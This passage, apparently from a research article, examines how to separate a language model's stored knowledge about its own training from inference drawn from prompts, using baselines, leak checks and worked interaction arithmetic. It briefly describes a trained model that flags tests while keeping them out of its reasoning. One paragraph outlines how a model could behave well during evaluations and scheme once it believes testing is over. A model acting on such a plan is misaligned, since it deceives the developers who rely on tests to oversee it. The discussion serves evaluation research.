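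The model might still make the choice silently and infer the five weights from it. But one choice reveals little about five weights, and the choice would depend on the stored preferences. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examined their own decision-making or whether training on choices also taught them to describe those choices correctly. This question matters for claims about introspection, but it matters less for telling stored knowledge from in-context inference, because the information came from training in both cases.

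Facts about training need the same separation. If a model flatters the user and is then asked in the same conversation whether training rewarded flattery, it can infer the answer from its reply.

#### Tools and files

Some tests need a search tool, which may find the answers. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) uses GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants whose questions often appear online as examples. Its filter removes any search result that contains both the test question and the exact answer. A page that gives the answer in other words, or without the question, still gets through. A newly drawn fact won't be on the web unless someone has published it, so the greater danger is a local file, such as a training log or the experimenter's list of values.

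Experimenters can check whether a suspected leak matters by closing it and rerunning the test. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) did this for a method that finds worked examples and shows them to a model while it solves a problem. For each test problem, the researchers blocked every example with the same final answer, which removed between 200 and about 6,000 examples. Accuracy hardly changed, so copied answers don't explain why the method helps. A drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because blocking can also remove useful examples.

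#### Written reasoning

If a model reasons in writing, it can deduce a fact that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues examined facts that, by their measure, models had not stored and could not answer directly. With reasoning switched on, the models got 5% to 20% of these right. Some of the correct answers may have been educated guesses, and others may have been stored facts that the measure had missed.

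Researchers can instead leave reasoning on and read it for signs of inference. Berglund and colleagues read ten outputs per task to see whether the model recited a chatbot's description before answering, and found no cases. This is weak evidence, because a model that recited the description 26% of the time would still produce ten outputs without it about 5% of the time.

Reading a model's reasoning also misses anything the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues' X100 model adds a section sign when it recognises a test. When told its name, it added the sign for almost every exam question, but it mentioned a test-like question in its reasoning in only 17% of cases. This is an extreme example, because they had trained it not to write about tests.

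Switching reasoning off doesn't prevent silent inference either. Some recent models can combine four or five facts without writing anything down, so a clue several steps from the answer may still let them infer it.

### Crossing training with prompting

Cleaning can't prove that every clue is gone, so the last step is to measure what training and the prompt each contribute. This is done by testing two copies of a model, each with and without a known clue. In the example of the twenty features, only one copy has learned from documents which feature earned the bonus, and the clue might be a file name that hints at the feature. The figures in this table are invented.

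| Correct answers (invented) | No clue | Clue in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy without the fact in its training | 5% | 48% |
| Copy with the fact in its training | 62% | 81% |

Training alone adds 62 − 5 = 57 percentage points, and the clue alone adds 48 − 5 = 43. If the two effects simply added up, a model with both would be right 5 + 57 + 43 = 105% of the time, which is impossible. The actual figure is 81%, so the interaction, or the difference from simple addition, is

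81 − 62 − 48 + 5 = −24 points.

The interaction is negative because the clue and the model's memory supply some of the same answers. The clue adds 43 points for the untrained copy but only 19 for the trained one, which already gets most answers right from memory.

A negative interaction doesn't mean that the clue interferes with recall. Suppose the two sources work independently, so that an answer is wrong only if memory, the clue and a lucky guess all fail. The untrained copy is wrong 52% of the time with the clue, and the trained copy is wrong 38% of the time without it. Both figures already include the 95% chance that a guess fails, so their product has to be divided by 0.95 to avoid counting it twice:

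0.38 × 0.52 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21.

If recall and the clue worked independently, the trained copy would therefore answer about 79% of questions correctly, close to the 81% in the table. If the clue had helped only when the model already remembered the fact, its score would have stayed at 62%. A score below 62% would suggest that the clue was suppressing recall, as false statements in a prompt often do.

The table also shows how simpler experiments can mislead. Someone who tested only the trained copy with the clue present would see 81% and might attribute it all to stored knowledge. Comparing it with an untrained copy given the same clue would show a difference of 81 − 48 = 33 points, which understates the effect of training alone. The 57-point difference without the clue is the best measure of stored knowledge.

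The score with neither source is 5% here, which is what guessing among twenty features would give. A score of 20% would mean that either an unknown clue remained or the feature was easier to guess than the experimenter thought. This check can't detect something in the prompt that helps only a model that has already stored the fact, because the score would still be 5%.

The untrained copy should still be fine-tuned on the same documents, with the name of the feature left out. Otherwise the copies would also differ in how much they had read about bonuses. A copy that had learned about a different feature would be a poor substitute, because it would tend to name that feature and could score below 5%.

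With 200 runs for each figure in the table, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 11 points. More runs would reduce that margin, but the feature drawn might still be unusually easy to remember. To reduce that risk, the experimenter needs to repeat the whole procedure with other features.

### When a clean prompt prevents recall

Removing clues may also make it harder for a model to recall what it has stored. Berglund and colleagues tested the same set of trained GPT-3 models with several prompts. Accuracy was 42% with the format that the training data used for examples, 37% with a plain sentence and 19% with a line of computer code. The 42% format also let the model write out a thought first, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. Adding a worked example as a hint reduced one prompt's accuracy from 34% to 8%.

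A fact may also be accessible only in a certain context. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that models describe a trained behaviour less well when it depends on a trigger. An empty prompt doesn't contain the trigger, and an outsider testing a commercial model usually won't know what it is.

The remedy is to add cues that help recall without containing the answer. The safest cues, such as an instruction to think step by step, contain no information about the facts being tested. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that this instruction raised a gpt-oss model's recall on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

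Meaningless filler improved accuracy more in an experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, the filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of difficult factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler can't give away the answers because its words are the same for every question, but the model may use the extra text to infer answers silently as well as to recall them.

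Gekhman and colleagues also listed the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, deleted any statement that gave the answer, and showed the list to the same model with reasoning switched off. The list helped more than filler of similar length. For example, Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal without the list, but correctly named Birendra with it.

That list included the first nine kings, so it also ruled out nine wrong answers. The researchers deliberately kept other mentions of an answer that didn't link it to the question. This suited a study of how reasoning helps recall, but a test for stored knowledge would have to remove every mention.

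Calderon and colleagues measured storage using the opening of a training document, which can also hint at the answer. They chose only facts that the preceding text didn't make easy to guess, and a test of facts about training would need the same precaution.

A name can also serve as a cue if the model has stored facts about itself under that name. When Donnelly and colleagues used a system message that identified their model as an X100 model, without mentioning the section sign, the share of replies with the sign rose from 0.5% to 18.9% on one set of multiple-choice safety questions. They didn't run the original model with this message. This omission hardly matters here, because no one would guess a section sign from the name X100, but it would matter for a fact that is easier to guess.

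Practice can also make models' reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to state the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, then tested them on the other half. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers had drawn all the weights independently, so the practice examples contained no information about the tested weights, and the models must have stored more than their first reports showed.

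Before using a cue, an experimenter should check that it doesn't give the answer away. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) includes a prompt for having a language model judge whether a hint would let a person derive the answer with confidence. Rejecting every hint that fails this check would remove the obvious leaks, but it would miss a hint that narrows twenty features down to two.

A more reliable check is to give the cue to the copy that never learned the fact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cue raises the trained copy's score from 62% to 74% and leaves the untrained copy at 5%. The interaction is +12 points, and the cue has helped recall without revealing any of the answer. If the untrained copy's score instead rises to 15%, the cue gives away part of the answer, so the trained copy's 12-point gain no longer measures how much more it remembered.

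## Baselines that show how much can be answered without stored knowledge

Even a carefully cleaned test may contain clues that the experimenter missed, and a model can still guess well. To estimate how much of the model's score could come from clues and guessing, researchers compare it with a baseline, the score of a predictor that lacks the knowledge they want to measure. Baselines differ in what information the predictor gets, so beating one may be much weaker evidence of that knowledge than beating another.

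| Baseline | What the predictor has | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The question, but no training on the fact | Training changed the answers, or made the model more willing to answer |
| Shuffled prompts | The trained model, asked about something else | The answer depends on what the question is about |
| Input-only | The text of the question | That predictor can't reach the score from the text |
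| Another model | The same question and the same examples | The model has information that the examples don't give the other model |
| Generic question | The trained model, asked about AI systems in general | The answer fits this model better than a generic guess does |

### The untrained model and the shuffled prompt

The obvious baseline is the same model before it learned the fact. *Connecting the Dots*, the study in which GPT-3.5 worked out that "City 50337" was Paris, reports that this baseline is often too easy to beat. Models that had not been fine-tuned often refused to answer, which made their scores artificially low. If such a model refuses nine times out of ten and otherwise guesses at random among twenty features, it will be right 0.5% of the time. If fine-tuning teaches it only to stop refusing, its score rises to 5%, although it has learned nothing about the features.

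For most questions, the researchers used shuffled prompts. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter names, then asked it to define each function. To get the baseline for *x* + 14, they counted that definition as the correct answer but asked about the other functions. A model that answers "x + 14" to every question would score 100% on that function, but its baseline would also be 100%.

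The chance level follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model always gives one of the 19 definitions and is right a share *a* of the time. The rest of its answers are spread over 18 wrong definitions, so the average baseline is

(1 − *a*)/18.

A model with no relevant knowledge is right 1 time in 19, which makes the baseline (18/19)/18 = 1/19, or about 5.3%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the baseline falls to 0.6/18, or about 3.3%. Irrelevant replies lower it further, and the paper calls this more forgiving. But the comparison stays fair if the model gives irrelevant replies equally often to all the questions, because they lower both its score and its baseline.

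Shuffling doesn't work if every trained model has the same right answer. In another task, all the models had learned exactly two functions and were asked how many there were. The researchers used the untrained model as the baseline and made it choose one of five lettered options. GPT-3.5 gave the right option a probability of about 20%, the same as chance. GPT-4 gave it much less, so even a model that can't refuse may score below chance because it prefers a wrong answer.

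For a fact about a model's own training, experimenters can shuffle between copies of the model instead of between names. In the coin task, for example, half of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on coins with a 70% bias, and half on coins with an 80% bias. When asked which bias their coins had, all of them preferred 80%, so the first group seemed to have learned nothing. But the second group preferred 80% more strongly, enough to assign 22 of the 24 models to the right group. Copies trained with different rewards might all say that training rewarded accuracy, yet differ in how likely they are to say it.

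A shuffled prompt doesn't reveal whether the question contains clues. If a function's name hinted at its definition, the shuffled prompt would remove that hint by asking about a different function, and the model would beat the baseline without having learned anything.

### Predictors that see only the text

An input-only baseline measures such clues directly. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) applied this kind of baseline to common test sets for membership inference attacks, which are methods for determining whether a model trained on a particular text. Simple predictors with no knowledge of the model could reliably separate the training texts from the others because the two groups differed. If all the texts outside the training data are recent, for example, a date is enough to identify them. A model asked whether it trained on a certain article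 could use the same shortcut, answering "no" whenever the article mentions a recent event. To avoid such differences, the paper recommends splitting a single collection at random into training and test texts.

In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues designed a test in which Llama had to predict labels derived from its own activity as it read accounts of right and wrong actions. Llama saw labelled accounts in its prompt and then labelled new ones better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues later applied input-only controls to this test.

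When Singh and colleagues scrambled the data behind the labels, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. But the scrambled labels still depended on Llama's activity, so a model that could observe that activity could in principle have predicted them perfectly.

In another version of the test, the labels showed whether activity was high or low along one of the directions in which it varied most, regardless of what that direction meant. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from each account's words, as represented before the model's first layer. The classifiers matched or beat the model. They had the same number of examples as the model, unlike in the researchers' later comparison on Belief Dominance, so extra examples don't explain the result.

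This means that Llama's score is no evidence of access to its own activity, though Llama may not have used the same features of the text as the classifiers. A classifier's failure would be harder to interpret, because a simple classifier can miss a clue that a language model would detect. In that case, an experimenter should also give the questions to a capable model that has never learned the facts.

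Another option is to make the text useless as a clue. Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activity, but a model can do this by writing a kind sentence when the examples call for one. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score calculated from its activity and tried to raise that score. A reader who saw only the conversation couldn't tell what the score measured.

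With neutral sentences, activity in the middle layer became more "positive" over time whether the score rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity, or was random. Without the last two conditions, it would have looked as if the model was controlling its activity. Across all the models and datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

Singh and colleagues also added a prompt-only control to an earlier experiment, in which Claude models had sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into the models' internal activity. In the control trials, nothing was inserted, and the prompt merely told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Two open models that could detect real insertions often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

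### Another model with the same information

A second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour is a stronger baseline than an input-only predictor, which has no information about the model under test. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and a different model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same kind and number of examples. A typical question quoted a prompt and asked for the second character of the first model's reply. Others asked whether the reply would be an even number or would favour wealth. Both models had to answer without written reasoning, and the test used datasets that had not appeared in training.

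| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could predict it, so a difference in general ability doesn't explain the advantage. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. The models did need the training, because before it GPT-4o was right about itself only 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

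Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it further in prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised its earlier habits, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

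Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the second character, "u". This would explain why models couldn't predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, because they can't produce a long reply in a single pass through the network. Binder and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

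If they are right, a model can beat this baseline without having stored any statement about itself. Simulation would help with a question about training only if the answer shows in the model's behaviour. A model might simulate its reply to a bad poem, notice that the reply is flattering and infer that training rewarded flattery. It can't find its cutoff date this way unless it can already recall the date.

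Even for behaviour, a model doesn't always predict itself better than another model does. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of behaviour. They looked for surprising replies, edited the prompts and measured what changed. For example, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model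 did. The paper calls earlier results on planted hints mixed, and cites *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) as a case where the model itself did have an advantage. The two trained models are small, so larger ones might behave differently.

The same control works for a model's settings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary, the models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the others. They tended to report a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting.

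A second model may also do worse simply because it knows less about the subject. To avoid this, Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's answers about grammar and likely next words predict its own word probabilities better than the answers of a model with nearly identical knowledge do. The 21 open models they tested did not pass. In a test about training, the comparison model could be a copy of the same model whose last round of training rewarded something else.

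### The same question about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar also changed the subject of the question. Their nine evaluations included demographic bias, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. They tested nine models from six labs, three of them both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries. The table shows how well predicted rates of each behaviour correlated with measured rates across situations.

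| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's record in other situations | +0.19 | Not tested | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The last figure in the middle row comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which read each model's record and predicted the rest. It used these records better than the models themselves did. The last figure in each of the other two rows is the average of what the remaining models predicted about themselves.

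More information improved the predictions. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be noise, so the generic question wasn't clearly better than the personal one. The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, so it doesn't show that any one of them understood the target model better than the target understood itself. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others.

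The self-predictions may still contain a little information specific to the model. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how the other models behaved, the predictions made from the exact questions kept a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. But the model could also have achieved this by reading the questions well.

All these results concern rates of behaviour across many situations, which a model has probably never seen written down. But a single sentence in a fine-tuning document can often state a fact about training, such as a cutoff date.

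The control is easy to adapt. An experimenter could ask "What kind of reply did your training reward?" in one conversation and "What kind of reply does training usually reward in AI assistants?" in another, with the same answer options. Both conversations should use the same system message, and it shouldn't address the model as "you", or the second question would still be partly about the model. The experimenter would score both answers against what is true of this model. If the generic answer is right as often as the personal one, the personal answer isn't evidence that the model has stored knowledge about its own training.

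Another useful baseline is to score each model's answer against the facts about other models. For example, GPT-4o correctly reports a cutoff of October 2023, but five models from other companies report the same date.

### When shared knowledge is also stored knowledge

One objection is that this treats GPT-4o unfairly. OpenAI may have taught it the date during fine-tuning, and the date would still be stored knowledge even though other models repeat it. Similarly, if nearly every developer uses human feedback, a model that has stored the fact that it was trained this way gives the same answer as a model that is guessing.

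The objection is correct about what a failure means. If the generic answer is right with probability *g*, the personal answer can beat it by at most 1 − *g*. When *g* is 0.95, even perfect knowledge gains only 5 percentage points, which a small test could easily miss. Before drawing a conclusion from a failure, an experimenter therefore needs to know how much room there was for specific knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this as

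1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.85 and *c* is 0.90, only about 11% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. They use the estimate to rank their evaluations, since its exact value depends on which models are in the study. The other models' average behaviour predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, far better than any self-report did, but they don't require self-reports to beat it.

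The other-model baseline is too strict for a different reason. Binder and colleagues define introspection to exclude facts that a stronger model could report after receiving the first model's training data. For example, they write that GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI is unlikely to be introspection, because the fact is probably in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. But if the fact is in the fine-tuning data, reporting it is a plain case of stored knowledge. The second model should therefore have the documents that state the fact when the test is for introspection, but lack them when the test is for stored knowledge.

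Outsiders can't make a copy of a commercial model that lacks one fact, but they can test the model on facts on which it differs from the norm, such as an unusual training method or a cutoff date that no other model reports. GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023 is a poor test because the generic guess is also right. Claude Opus 4.7's cutoff of January 2026 is a better test, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the date.

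The objection doesn't turn a shared answer into evidence, however, because models that have stored no such date give the same answer.

The distinction may matter less for scheming. Most developers test their models before release, so a model could assume that its own developer does too, and behave well until it believes the tests are over. If the assumption is true, this plan works as well as it would with stored knowledge of the developer's actual tests. A model that does no better than the generic-question baseline could still know enough to scheme.

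### Knowing a fact and knowing that it applies to oneself

A model may also store a specific fact about its training without connecting the fact to itself. Berglund and colleagues give the example of Brad Pitt with amnesia, who could know facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that they are about him. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counts a self-report as evidence only if this connection exists, meaning that the word "I" refers to the system that produces it.

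Šekrst studied when in training a model starts to write as an AI, using a version of the open model OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. After pretraining alone, the model often wrote about chatbots in the third person. First-person statements as an AI were only 0.065 times as common, and 74% of them came in continuations of a story about a chatbot. After fine-tuning and further training, first-person statements were 1.95 times as common as third-person ones. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a corpus that closely matches the pretraining text, compared with well over 2,000 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues.

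Even the finished model did not reliably answer as itself. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day 24 times out of 25. Without the chat template, it lost most of the self-description it had been trained to give. An experimenter who removes the template to get rid of clues may therefore also remove what makes the model answer as itself. Most of these questions were about consciousness, and the model is tiny by commercial standards, so the effect may be weaker on other topics or in larger models.

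Asking the same question about a different subject can distinguish between possible sources of a model's answer about its training. The table assumes that Claude Opus 4.7's training data ends in January 2026, that its generic guess would be October 2023, and that the prompt contains neither its name nor a date.

| Question | Date stored as its own | Date stored under the name, but the model doesn't know its name | No date stored |
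|---|---|---|---|
| When does your training data end? | January 2026 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| When does Claude Opus 4.7's training data end? | January 2026 if it also knows its name | January 2026 | October 2023 |
| When does a typical AI model's training data end? | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model in the middle column has no stored date for the end of its training data, and would conclude the opposite from the second question alone.
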